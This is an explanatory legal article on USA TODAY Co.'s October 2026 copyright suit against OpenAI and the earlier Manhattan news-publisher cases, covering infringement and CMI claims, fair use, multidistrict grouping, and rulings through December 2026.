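# USA TODAY Co.'s October 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and the earlier news-publisher cases in Manhattan

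## The copyright claims and court procedures involved

On 8 October 2026 USA TODAY Co., the American newspaper publisher formerly called Gannett, and 13 affiliated companies sued OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, in the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court in Manhattan. They allege that OpenAI copied hundreds of thousands of articles from 19 of their newspapers into ChatGPT's training data without a licence, and are seeking more than $250 million, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY becomes the latest publisher to sue OpenAI* (2026). News publishers have been suing OpenAI in that court since December 2023. This section compares the new suit's claims, scope and demand with those of the earlier cases, and covers whether the court has joined it to them.

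PayAuthors' *USA Today and 13 other Gannett newspaper companies sue OpenAI* (2026) lists three claims in the new complaint: copyright infringement, vicarious infringement and the removal of copyright management information. Earlier news suits include a fourth claim, contributory infringement. All four claims depend on where and how a copy of an article was made.

### Where a language model may copy an article

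A language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to follow a given text, using patterns from the text its developer trained it on. Copying may occur during collection, training, grounding or output.

Collecting training text begins with a crawler, a program that automatically visits websites and saves their pages. Two collections, WebText and Common Crawl, recur in the news cases. OpenAI assembled WebText from pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. Common Crawl is a much larger archive maintained by a non-profit organisation of the same name. The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training*, includes comments in which the non-profit says its archive supplied 82% of the raw text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Developers then filter out poor pages, merge collections, and remove clutter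 such as "next" buttons from the text. This cleaning may also remove the names of an article's author and owner. Some developers sample favoured sources more often than others, which leaves duplicates of those sources in the final set.

The plaintiffs say that training makes further copies of the works. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a body of federal judges that groups similar lawsuits, summarised the parties' description of the process in its *Transfer Order* (2025). The developer allegedly stores encoded copies of the works in computer memory and repeatedly passes them through the model with some words hidden. After each pass, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to bring the predicted words closer to the hidden ones. GPT-4 has about 1.76 trillion parameters. "Training" can cover several rounds of this process, with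 different texts and aims, so the U.S. Copyright Office warns that the word alone may obscure which data a developer used and why.

It is harder to establish whether the finished model still contains copies. OpenAI told the Office that a model consists of "large strings of numbers" reflecting statistical relationships. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade association, answered that a model able to produce articles word for word has the same effect as one that retains them, whatever the mechanism. The researchers A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann take a middle position, arguing that the patterns a model learns can be very general or very specific, and that a specific enough pattern is the memorised text. As an illustration, the report describes an experiment in which researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 model the first word of Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas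 sleep furiously". The model assigned "green" a probability of 20% and every later word more than 90%. OpenAI and other developers accept that some memorisation happens but describe it as rare and unintended.

Grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation, happens after training, when someone uses the chatbot. The system fetches web pages in response to a question and builds its answer from them. A page may be a story that a newspaper published that morning, months after the model's training ended. A legal defence of training does not automatically cover this copying.

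Output is the answer the user sees. It may repeat an article's wording because the model memorised the article or because the system has just fetched it. An output claim is a claim that such answers infringe copyright, separate from any claim about training.

### The four claims

An invented example helps to separate the claims. The *Port Ashby Courier* publishes a subscriber-only, 900-word investigation by its reporter Joan Pike into the town's leaking gas mains. A chatbot developer's crawler saves the article, the developer trains a model on it, and the chatbot later repeats four paragraphs of it to a user.

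Direct infringement means copying or distributing a protected work oneself without permission. The *Courier* must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the developer copied original expression from the article, but not that the developer meant to infringe. It must also separate Pike's prose from the facts Pike uncovered, because copyright protects Pike's paragraphs but leaves anyone, including a chatbot, free to report facts such as the number of leaking mains in their own words. Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* see this as a central difficulty for news publishers, who must show either that their prose was used or that chatbots are diluting the market for human journalism. The difficulty is greater for output than for collection, because a crawler that saves the page copies all of Pike's sentences along with the facts.

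The developer may argue that the user made the copy in the chat window by asking for the article. The next two claims address that possibility. Both are claims of secondary liability, which is liability for someone else's infringement, and both fail if nobody infringed directly.

Vicarious infringement also requires that the defendant had the right and ability to control the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it. The defendant need not have known about the infringement. If a user got the chatbot to reproduce Pike's whole investigation and posted it on a public website, the *Courier* would argue that the developer could have blocked the answer or closed the account, and that people pay for the chatbot partly because it gives them paywalled news. The financial interest can be hard to prove. In a music-piracy case against Cox Communications, an internet provider, a federal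 appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because customers paid Cox the same monthly fee whether they infringed or not. A developer with flat-rate subscriptions would probably make a similar argument.

The same case changed the test for contributory infringement. Courts had long held defendants liable if they knew of another's infringement and materially helped it. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a service provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, the copyright owner can show that intent by proving that the provider either induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to infringement. The law professor Tyler Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in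 Copyright Law*, reads the majority as seemingly rejecting the older standard. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but not with that narrowing, as AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) explains. AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, had urged the Court to keep the older test.

Under the old standard, the *Courier* might have relied on letters warning the developer that users were extracting its articles, and proof that the developer kept serving those users. It would now look for an advertisement inviting people to read paywalled newspapers for free, or for a product with little use except getting around paywalls. A general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, and lawful use counted in Cox's favour. But the comparison is imperfect, because an internet provider carries files that its customers choose,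 whereas a chatbot composes the text in question.

The last claim concerns labels. Copyright management information (CMI) includes a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, the copyright notice and the terms of use. Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids three things when done without authority:

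- intentionally removing or altering CMI;
- distributing CMI while knowing that someone has removed or altered it;
- distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed or altered its CMI.

In each case the plaintiff must also prove that the defendant knew, or in a civil suit had reasonable grounds to know, that the act would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal an infringement.

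If the developer's cleaning program deleted the headline, Pike's byline and the *Courier*'s copyright notice before training, the *Courier* could allege removal. If the chatbot then gave users the four paragraphs without a byline, the *Courier* could also allege distribution. Proof that the program deleted the byline would not establish the second mental element, since a developer may say that it removed repetitive text to improve the model and did not have infringement in mind. The claim also depends partly on fair use, because if the law permits the copying, it is hard to identify an infringement that the missing byline concealed.

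### Fair use and who must prove it

Fair use is a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. The statute, printed in the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, lists four factors for a court to consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for non-profit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was to the whole;
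4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

Under the first factor, courts ask whether the new use merely replaces the original or is "transformative", meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character. The *Courier*'s developer would say that it used Pike's article to learn how language works. The *Courier* would reply that the product answers the same questions for the same readers. The second factor helps the developer somewhat, because factual writing receives less protection than fiction. The third factor somewhat helps the *Courier*, because the crawler took the entire article, although courts have accepted complete copying where a legitimate purpose required it. Lost subscriptions and licence fees count under the fourth factor.

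Courts have no formula for combining the fair use factors. The House of Representatives report on the 1976 statute, reprinted in the U.S. Code, calls fair use an "equitable rule of reason" and says each case must be decided on its own facts. It also treats commercial purpose as relevant but not conclusive. A court may reach different conclusions about different acts, so training on Pike's article might be fair use even if reprinting it in an answer is not.

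The Supreme Court described fair use as an affirmative defence in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), so the *Courier* first has to prove infringement, and the developer then has to prove that its use was fair. If the evidence on fair use is evenly balanced, the developer loses on that point because it carries the burden of proof.

### Why registration matters

Copyright exists from the moment a reporter writes an article, but under section 411(a) of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, the owner of an American work generally cannot sue for infringement until it has registered the copyright with the U.S. Copyright Office. If the Office refuses a proper application, the owner may still sue after notifying the Office. The date of registration also affects which kinds of damages the owner may claim. Section 411(a) refers only to infringement suits, and most courts that have considered the question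 do not require registration for claims under section 1202, which protects copyright management information (CMI) such as bylines and copyright notices. Section 1202 is therefore attractive to publishers with large unregistered archives.

### How courts group similar suits

Lawsuits can be connected in four ways that are easy to confuse. In the loosest, two suits are pending in the same court. The Southern District of New York has dozens of judges and normally assigns each new suit to one of them at random. If the *Courier* and a second newspaper both sued the developer there, two judges might hear the suits on separate schedules, and neither judge's rulings would bind the other.

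The court may instead treat the suits as related and assign both to one judge, who then has to learn the technology only once. Each suit still keeps its own docket number, evidence, motions and trial.

In multidistrict litigation (MDL), the Judicial Panel may send suits from different federal districts to a single judge if they share questions of fact and the transfer will be convenient for parties and witnesses and promote the just and efficient conduct of the cases. The transfer covers only pretrial work, such as exchanging documents, questioning witnesses under oath and arguing motions. If a transferred suit is still unresolved after that work, it returns to the court it came from for trial. A suit filed in Manhattan does not need to be sent back because it is already in its original court.

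The multidistrict litigation (MDL) over OpenAI is *In re OpenAI*, No. 25-md-3143, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. When it created the MDL, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation rejected a suggestion to group only the news and copyright management information (CMI) suits, because those suits were all in Manhattan already and so lacked the "multidistrict character" that the statute requires. Suits in an MDL need not make the same claims, and the Panel noted that judges often run separate tracks for suits with different claims. A later suit that shares the facts of an existing MDL is called a tag-along case and may be added to it.

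Consolidation for trial goes further than combining suits for pretrial proceedings. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may hold one trial for suits that share a question of law or fact, so that one jury hears the common evidence once. Each plaintiff still receives its own judgment. Some of the confusion comes from the wording of the Panel's order, which assigns the OpenAI suits to Judge Stein for "coordinated or consolidated pretrial proceedings". News reports often shorten this to "consolidated", which can suggest a joint trial that nobody has ordered.

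### Stays and summary judgment

A stay is a court order pausing a case. While it lasts, the deadlines it covers stop running, and the parties usually do not exchange evidence or argue motions. A stay does not decide who is right or change the suit's filing date. A judge might stay the *Courier*'s suit until another newspaper's case settles a question common to both. Some stays cover only part of a case, such as the exchange of evidence.

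Summary judgment is a ruling without trial that can end a case. A judge may grant it when no material fact is in genuine dispute and the law entitles one side to win. The judge works from documents and sworn testimony, does not decide which witness is more believable, and reads the evidence in favour of the side opposing the motion. Both sides may ask for summary judgment at the same time, as the parties in the OpenAI MDL did on fair use in September 2026, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The judge may then rule for either side, resolve some claims and leave others, or deny both requests.

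Fair use suits this procedure better than many defences do. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the final weighing of the factors is a legal question for judges, while disputes about the underlying facts may go to a jury. A judge could decide whether the use was fair if the *Courier* and the developer agreed on what the crawler took and how the model used it. They would need a trial to settle a dispute over whether the *Courier* had lost subscribers because of the chatbot, if the answer could change the outcome.

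## The first news suits, December 2023 to June 2024

The New York Times filed the first news suit on 27 December 2023, and other publishers had filed four more by the end of June 2024. All the publishers alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their articles without permission. Their claims differed, mainly because some had registered their copyrights and others had not.

| Plaintiff | Filed | Defendants | Titles | Claims first pleaded |
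|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 27 December 2023 | OpenAI, Microsoft | The New York Times and its other products, including The Athletic, Cooking and Wirecutter | Direct, vicarious and contributory infringement; CMI removal; unfair competition; trademark dilution |
| The Intercept | 28 February 2024 | OpenAI, Microsoft | The Intercept | CMI removal; distribution of copies without CMI |
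| Raw Story and AlterNet | 28 February 2024 | OpenAI | Raw Story, AlterNet | CMI removal |
| Daily News and seven other Alden papers | 30 April 2024 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Chicago Tribune, Denver Post, New York Daily News, Orange County Register, Orlando Sentinel, St. Paul Pioneer Press, San Jose Mercury News, South Florida Sun Sentinel | Largely the same as the Times's |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 27 June 2024 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Mother Jones, Reveal | Copyright infringement; CMI removal |

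### The New York Times

The Times sued Microsoft as well as OpenAI because it regards the two companies as partners in the copying. According to The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023), Microsoft had invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI and ran the cloud computers on which OpenAI trained its models. Microsoft also used the models in its chatbot, Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot.

The newspaper said it had registered more than three million works, so it already met the registration requirement for an infringement suit. JD Supra's *The New York Times Makes News by Suing* counts seven causes of action. Five are copyright claims: direct infringement, vicarious infringement, two forms of contributory infringement and the removal of copyright management information. The other two are unfair competition and trademark dilution, which means weakening a famous brand, for example by attaching its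 name to inferior goods.

The Times alleged that OpenAI had copied millions of its articles to train its models and had given them particular emphasis. It attached scores of examples in which the chatbots repeated or closely summarised its journalism. One concerned a Pulitzer Prize-winning 2019 series on predatory lending to New York taxi drivers, which was based on an 18-month investigation. The Times alleged that GPT-4 reproduced long passages of the series after minimal prompting, and its lawyers printed the model's text beside the original with the matching words in red. Memorisation is the most likely explanation for a match of that length, so the example supports the claim that OpenAI trained on Times articles as well as the claim that its models reproduce them, though it does not show how often ordinary users receive such text.

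The suit also covered grounding, the practice of fetching web pages to answer a question. The New York Times alleged that the chatbots drew on Microsoft Bing's search index and gave users longer excerpts and fuller summaries than a search page would. Readers who get the substance of an article from a chatbot have less reason to visit the newspaper's site. The Times said this cost it subscriptions, advertising, licence fees and the commissions it earns when readers buy products it recommends.

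### The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet

Two months later, the law firm Loevy & Loevy filed two nearly identical suits, one for the investigative site The Intercept and one for the progressive political sites Raw Story and AlterNet. Only The Intercept sued Microsoft. A spokesman explained that Raw Story and AlterNet had a news partnership with the company (Bauder, 2024, *Digital news outlets file lawsuit against OpenAI*).

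Neither suit included a claim for copyright infringement. Bauder reported that a print newspaper such as the Times could register its material in bulk, an option digital publications did not then have. Raw Story and AlterNet had published more than 400,000 articles between them. In a draft complaint attached to Raw Story Media's *Notice of Motion* (2025), they called the cost of registration "significant and often prohibitive" and noted that a claim under section 1202 does not require registration. Section 1203 of the same Act also let them seek at least $2,500 per violation without proving a financial loss. But they had to prove what OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, when it removed the bylines and notices.

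To show that knowledge, the publishers alleged that OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT on articles with the CMI intact but chose to strip it out, and so taught the chatbot not to credit journalists. According to Steptoe, a law firm that summarised both complaints, Raw Story and AlterNet also argued that OpenAI had a motive, because users would be less willing to pass on ChatGPT's answers if they saw that someone else owned the underlying text.

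The three outlets had little evidence at first. They relied on public recreations of OpenAI's training data that contained their articles, and did not name any particular stories that OpenAI had taken.

### The Daily News and seven other papers

The eight newspapers that sued on 30 April 2024 all belonged to the investment firm Alden Global Capital. Their lawyers came from Rothwell, Figg, Ernst & Manbeck (Rothwell Figg), one of the two firms acting for the Times, which also appears in the USA TODAY Co. suit of October 2026. The Alden papers brought much the same case as the Times, including the claims over copyright management information and trademarks, but had not tried to negotiate first. A source familiar with the papers' owners told Axios that they preferred to sue, and that Alden might later add more of its 60-odd dailies to the suit (*Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for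 copyright infringement*).

The papers emphasize answers that chatbots made up. In one example from their complaint, ChatGPT told a user that the Chicago Tribune had recommended an infant lounger. The Tribune had never endorsed it, and the manufacturer had recalled it after infant deaths, according to Michigan Public's *Eight newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement*. Copyright law offers little help with an answer like this because the chatbot copied no Tribune article. The trademark claim matters because it addresses the harm to the newspaper's name.

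The papers asked the court to award damages, stop the copying, and order OpenAI to destroy any models that incorporate their work. Gary Marcus, a psychology professor at New York University, told Michigan Public that retraining could cost about $100 million for an earlier model and $1 billion or more for a future one. He added that deleting the newspapers' own web addresses from the data would not be enough, because users of sites such as Reddit paste articles into their posts.

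### The Center for Investigative Reporting

The Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit, publishes Mother Jones magazine and produces the radio show and podcast Reveal. It also hired Loevy & Loevy, but unlike the firm's earlier clients, it sued for copyright infringement as well as CMI removal. As evidence that OpenAI had trained on its work, it cited a dataset that OpenAI had acknowledged using for an earlier model. The dataset contained thousands of links to the Mother Jones website, and the text prepared from such pages usually lacked the author, title or copyright notice, according to ABC News' *News nonprofit sues ChatGPT maker OpenAI and Microsoft for 'exploitative' copyright infringement*.

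The Center worried more about summaries than about word-for-word copying. Its chief executive, Monika Bauerlein, told the Associated Press that the organisation depends on people finding its work and deciding to support it. If they see that work only through a chatbot, she said, their relationship is with the chatbot. That is a real threat to a publisher that relies on donations, but it is harder to turn into an infringement claim than the Times's taxi example, because a summary may convey an article's facts without its wording.

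### OpenAI's replies and the publishers' answers

OpenAI publicly dismissed the Times's allegations as "without merit", according to Akin Gump's *New York Times Accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of Copyright Infringement* (2023). Its main defence was fair use. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a running account of the dispute, argues that training is a "transformative" analysis of text that does not replace the originals or harm their market. The Times had already argued in its complaint that there is nothing transformative about using articles to build a product that competes with them for the same readers.

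OpenAI's argument is strongest if a court considers only training, when the model processes an article and no reader sees it. The Times wants the court to judge training by the resulting product, and its examples of copied output support that approach.

OpenAI had earlier called verbatim copying "a rare bug", admitting that it happens. In a motion to dismiss parts of the suit, filed on 26 February 2024, it accused the Times of getting its examples by manipulating prompts to force ChatGPT to repeat articles. It said ordinary people do not use ChatGPT that way.

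The Times filed its opposition on 11 March, according to the docket in The Fashion Law's *New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation, et al*. The newspaper said it had simply given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of an article and let the model continue. Ian Crosby, one of its lawyers, said publicly that it had only used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying. The method is a reasonable test of memorisation, since a model is unlikely to complete a long passage word for word unless it has retained it. It is a weaker test of commercial harm, because someone trying to avoid paying for an article will not usually have its opening sentences. OpenAI's objection is therefore stronger on lost readers than on copying.

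OpenAI also pointed to publishers that had chosen to work with it. It had signed agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023, and by the end of June 2024 it had added the Financial Times, Le Monde, Prisa Media, The Atlantic and News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal. Time magazine announced its deal on the same day that the Center for Investigative Reporting announced its suit. OpenAI says it had also been negotiating in good faith with The New York Times, and learned of the lawsuit by reading about it in the newspaper. The Times says it had spent months seeking "fair value" for its work without reaching an agreement.

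The licences help both sides. Axios observed that deals worth millions of dollars a year undermined the Times's argument that it should receive billions. Raw Story and AlterNet alleged that OpenAI had acknowledged that it needed licences and then offered them nothing. Bauerlein asked why journalism should be the one thing AI companies do not pay for, when they pay for offices, electricity and staff.

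Under the fourth fair-use factor, publishers can cite the agreements as evidence of a licensing market, in which unlicensed training deprives them of fees. OpenAI can reply that a licence may buy things that fair use would not provide. The Associated Press agreement, for example, gives OpenAI access to part of the agency's text archive. The strength of the publishers' evidence therefore depends on how much of the price was for training, which the companies' public announcements do not make clear.

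### The dismissal of Raw Story's suit and the appeal

Raw Story and AlterNet were the first of these plaintiffs to lose. Federal courts may hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court held that a breach of a statute is not enough by itself, and that the harm must closely resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognised. In that case, a credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists, but only those whose reports it had sent to businesses could claim damages.

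Judge Colleen McMahon applied that reasoning on 7 November 2024. Raw Story and AlterNet had compared the removal of CMI to copyright infringement, which is a traditional injury. McMahon rejected the comparison because section 1202 does not forbid copying. A developer could reproduce a whole article without violating it if the byline and notices stayed in place. The plaintiffs also had not alleged that ChatGPT gave anyone a copy of their work without its CMI. Without such distribution, McMahon saw no concrete harm and dismissed the claim for damages.

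The plaintiffs had also asked for an order requiring OpenAI to remove the stripped articles from its training sets. OpenAI accepted that distributing them without credit could cause a recognised injury, but disputed that this was likely. McMahon agreed with OpenAI, because ChatGPT draws on so much text that the chance of its plagiarising one of these articles seemed "remote", and because the plaintiffs' statistics on plagiarism concerned an older version of the chatbot. McMahon concluded that the plaintiffs' true complaint was that OpenAI had used their journalism without paying, a harm that section 1202 does not address.

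McMahon left room for a better complaint, and two weeks later the plaintiffs proposed a much more specific one. OpenAI's own published list showed that WebText, one of its training collections, included 33,598 web addresses from Raw Story and 23,183 from AlterNet. OpenAI had also disclosed that it extracted the text with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper. Dragnet separates an article from the rest of the page, including footers and copyright notices. When a data scientist working for the plaintiffs' lawyers ran it on sample pages, the copies matched the articles almost exactly but lacked the copyright notice, and most also lacked the author and title. The experiment is good evidence of what Dragnet does, but it is only an inference that OpenAI used the program to remove copyright management information (CMI) and not just to obtain clean text.

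The new draft also stated that OpenAI had probably saved each page before extracting the text, and that this process made unauthorised copies. McMahon refused the amendment on 3 April 2025, but this addition later proved decisive.

Two other judges in the same court disagreed with McMahon. Judge Jed Rakoff had found in The Intercept's case that removing CMI causes the same kind of harm as copyright infringement (Loeb & Loeb, *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). The day after McMahon's refusal, Judge Sidney Stein found that the Times, the Daily News papers and the Center for Investigative Reporting had standing for their CMI claims, although he dismissed some of those claims on other grounds. Raw Story Media then asked Stein to reconsider the dismissal of its case, arguing that it was now the only plaintiff denied standing. Stein declined in June. Whitford (2025) wrote in *US AI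 copyright appeal could settle DMCA uncertainty in cluster of cases* that the decision set up an appeal that could resolve the conflict.

The appeal went to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. At the hearing on 18 March 2026, two of the three judges questioned OpenAI's lawyer sceptically, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces skeptical Second Circuit panel in Raw Story Media appeal* (2026). The court revived the suit on 4 December 2026 (Patton, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

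The vote was two to one. Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that OpenAI made unauthorised copies of their articles while removing the CMI, and that this was a sufficient injury. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, reasoning that the plaintiffs would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left the CMI attached. Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, adds that the majority left open whether removing CMI is an injury on its own, the broader position Rakoff and Stein had taken.

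Jacobs's objection shows why the result is awkward. Raw Story and AlterNet had turned to section 1202 because they could not readily sue over copying, yet the court let them proceed because of the copying. The majority answered that standing requires only a recognised kind of injury, not a separate infringement claim. Other publishers in the Manhattan court can use the decision if they allege that OpenAI removed copyright information from their articles by a similar process.

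The Second Circuit ordered the trial court to let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, Raw Story (2026) reported in an article on its own case. As of 5 December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI violated section 1202 in handling their articles. The plaintiffs must still prove that OpenAI removed the CMI intentionally and had reason to know that doing so would assist or conceal infringement. McMahon did not address either question.

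## The cases are grouped and the claims narrowed, April 2025 to August 2026

On 3 April 2025, the day Judge McMahon refused to let Raw Story and AlterNet amend their complaint, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation grouped their suit with 11 others against OpenAI and assigned all 12 to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Over the next 16 months, Stein dismissed several of the publishers' claims, and the publishers dropped others after the Supreme Court changed the law. The publishers' central claim was that training on their articles infringed copyright. In the defendants' early motions, only OpenAI challenged that claim, and only the part about its oldest copying.

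### Why the Panel chose Manhattan

OpenAI had asked the Panel to group the cases in the Northern District of California, the federal court that covers San Francisco, where the company has its headquarters. Four of the 12 suits were pending there, three by book authors and one about transcripts of YouTube videos. The other eight were in Manhattan: the five news suits filed by June 2024 and three by authors.

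Microsoft, a defendant in several of the New York suits, was willing to go to either court. The plaintiffs in the YouTube case supported OpenAI's request, but every other plaintiff that responded opposed grouping the cases at all, arguing that the suits were too different. The book authors objected mainly to training on their books, while the newspapers also objected to ChatGPT's answers, and The Intercept and Raw Story did not allege copyright infringement. The Panel replied that every case would require much the same evidence about how OpenAI and Microsoft had built and trained their models.

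The objectors also said that the judges in California and New York were already coordinating informally and that the cases were too far along for a transfer to help. But the lawyers had questioned only four witnesses under oath, and at least 40 remained in the authors' class actions alone. The lawyers also could not agree on how to avoid questioning the same people twice. The Panel concluded that a single judge could settle such disputes once and prevent conflicting rulings.

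Manhattan was the natural choice because two-thirds of the suits were already there. Stein was hearing six of them, and both he and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had spent considerable time on the litigation. Several plaintiffs who opposed the grouping had named Manhattan as their second choice. OpenAI had wanted a single judge and got one, but in a different location from the one it wanted.

### The time limit on older copying

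Stein had already ruled on the companies' first motions to dismiss. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025) reported the results on 26 March. Stein gave his reasons on 4 April in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), which covers the suits by the Times, the Daily News papers and the Center for Investigative Reporting. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they could support the claim, so a publisher whose claim survives still has to prove it.

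Copyright owners have three years to sue. OpenAI argued that the Times and the Daily News papers had waited too long to challenge the training data it assembled and used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2019 and 2020. But in New York's federal courts, the three years start only when the owner discovers the infringement, or should have with reasonable care. OpenAI therefore had to show that the Times should have known of the infringement by 27 December 2020, and the Daily News papers by 30 April 2021.

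OpenAI's evidence included a November 2020 Times article in which the reporter Cade Metz wrote that the company had trained GPT-3 on nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet. Stein found that this general description did not put the Times on notice that OpenAI had copied its articles. He also rejected the idea that a sophisticated publisher has a special duty to investigate.

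Under the ruling, OpenAI can argue again that the claims were filed too late if it finds evidence of what the publishers knew. It may also have a stronger argument against publishers that sued later. For a suit filed on 8 October 2026, OpenAI would need to show only that the publisher should have discovered the older copying by 8 October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT made the company famous.

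### Contributory infringement in 2025

All three sets of plaintiffs argued that if it is users who infringe when a chatbot repeats an article, OpenAI and Microsoft are liable for helping them. The companies replied that they could be liable only if they knew about specific infringements or had deliberately avoided finding out. Federal courts in California apply that rule. The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Stein, required only that a defendant had reason to know. Stein found that the complaints met this lower standard. The Times had attached more than 100 pages of examples and told the companies that their products infringed its work.

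The companies also relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision that Sony was not liable for illegal copying by customers who bought its video recorders, because the recorders had many lawful uses. Stein distinguished that case because Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale, whereas the chatbots respond to every request, and because Sony had not built its recorders out of other people's programmes. More importantly, he read the 1984 decision as leaving room for liability for knowingly contributing to infringement, even without intending to cause it. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of liability a year after Stein's ruling.

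### Removing and distributing copyright information

Stein dealt separately with the ban on removing CMI, in section 1202(b)(1), and the ban on distributing copies without it, in section 1202(b)(3).

The Daily News papers and the Center for Investigative Reporting kept their removal claims against OpenAI. They explained in their complaints how Dragnet and Newspaper, OpenAI's text-extraction programs, discarded copyright notices. The Center added that OpenAI's data scientists must have known what the programs did. Stein accepted this as a plausible account of intentional removal. OpenAI objected that removing the information would not help anyone else infringe, but Stein held that a company can also violate the section by concealing its own infringement.

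The Times argued that OpenAI must have removed the bylines and notices during training, since the chatbots' answers did not include them. It lost this removal claim because, as Stein pointed out, the answers were only excerpts, so the training copies might have kept the information. All three sets of plaintiffs also lost their removal claims against Microsoft, because they offered no facts to suggest that Microsoft had removed anything.

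Stein dismissed all of the distribution claims. He interpreted "copies of works" to mean complete or nearly complete copies. The answers in the newspapers' complaints contained only parts of articles, sometimes in the wrong order, and many stopped mid-sentence. Stein reasoned that a broader reading could make people liable for quoting a few paragraphs without a byline. The Center had instead alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft passed copies to each other, citing a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that "we have the data". In context, Nadella was describing how Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

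Stein dismissed these CMI claims "without prejudice", which means that the publishers could try again with better allegations.

The outcome was similar in The Intercept's case, then before Judge Jed Rakoff. The Intercept claimed that both companies had removed CMI and distributed articles without it (Rakoff, 2025). Only the removal claim against OpenAI survived.

### Misappropriation, trademarks and summaries

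The Times and the Daily News papers had also sued for unfair competition by misappropriation, a claim under state law. Federal copyright law overrides most state claims about copying, but there is an exception for "hot news", which comes from a 1918 Supreme Court case between two news agencies. To use the exception, a publisher must show that its information is valuable because it is fresh, that the defendant is free-riding on its work, and that the free-riding threatens the existence of its service.

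The newspapers' own examples weakened their misappropriation claims. Many of their prompts named the article or publisher, and others quoted the article directly, so the companies were not passing off the news as their own. The newspapers also had not alleged that ChatGPT repeated the articles in these examples while the news was still fresh. The prompts may help to prove memorisation, but they were poor evidence of free-riding. The Times also claimed misappropriation of reviews from Wirecutter, its product-review site. Stein rejected that claim because the reviews were not urgent news and the chatbots had credited Wirecutter. He dismissed the misappropriation claims with prejudice, so the newspapers cannot bring them again.

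The Daily News papers kept their trademark claims. Stein found it plausible that the names of four of the papers, including the Chicago Tribune and The Denver Post, were nationally famous. The Center for Investigative Reporting, whose main worry was summaries, permanently lost the part of its infringement claim that concerned them. Stein held that the summaries, often bulleted lists of an article's main points, were not similar enough to the Center's own writing.

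### The Ziff Davis suit and the robots.txt ruling

Ziff Davis sued OpenAI in Delaware three weeks after the Panel's order, and the suit then joined the MDL as a tag-along case. The company owns more than 45 digital publications and brands, including CNET, Mashable, PCMag and IGN. Unlike the Times, it does not usually put its articles behind a paywall. It earns most of its money from advertising, licences and commissions on products its readers buy.

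It made nine claims. OpenAI challenged six of them, and Stein (2025) ruled on those six on 15 December 2025 in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. OpenAI did not challenge the two main infringement claims, about training and chatbot answers, or a trademark claim under Delaware law.

The newest issue concerned robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner does not want crawlers to visit. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI violated section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act because its crawler, GPTBot, ignored these instructions. That section forbids getting around technology that controls access to copyrighted work, for example by breaking encryption. According to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025), no court had previously decided this question in an AI copyright case.

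Stein dismissed the claim for two reasons. A robots.txt file does not control access, because a crawler can reach the page without a password or any other extra step. Stein compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". Ignoring such a request also does not count as circumvention, which requires an act such as decrypting a file or disabling a lock. Ziff Davis cited a 2007 case in which a court treated robots.txt as an access control, but there the file prevented people from viewing archived pages. Publishers can still sue for infringement if a crawler copies their pages, and they might have a stronger section 1201 claim if it got past a real barrier, such as a password.

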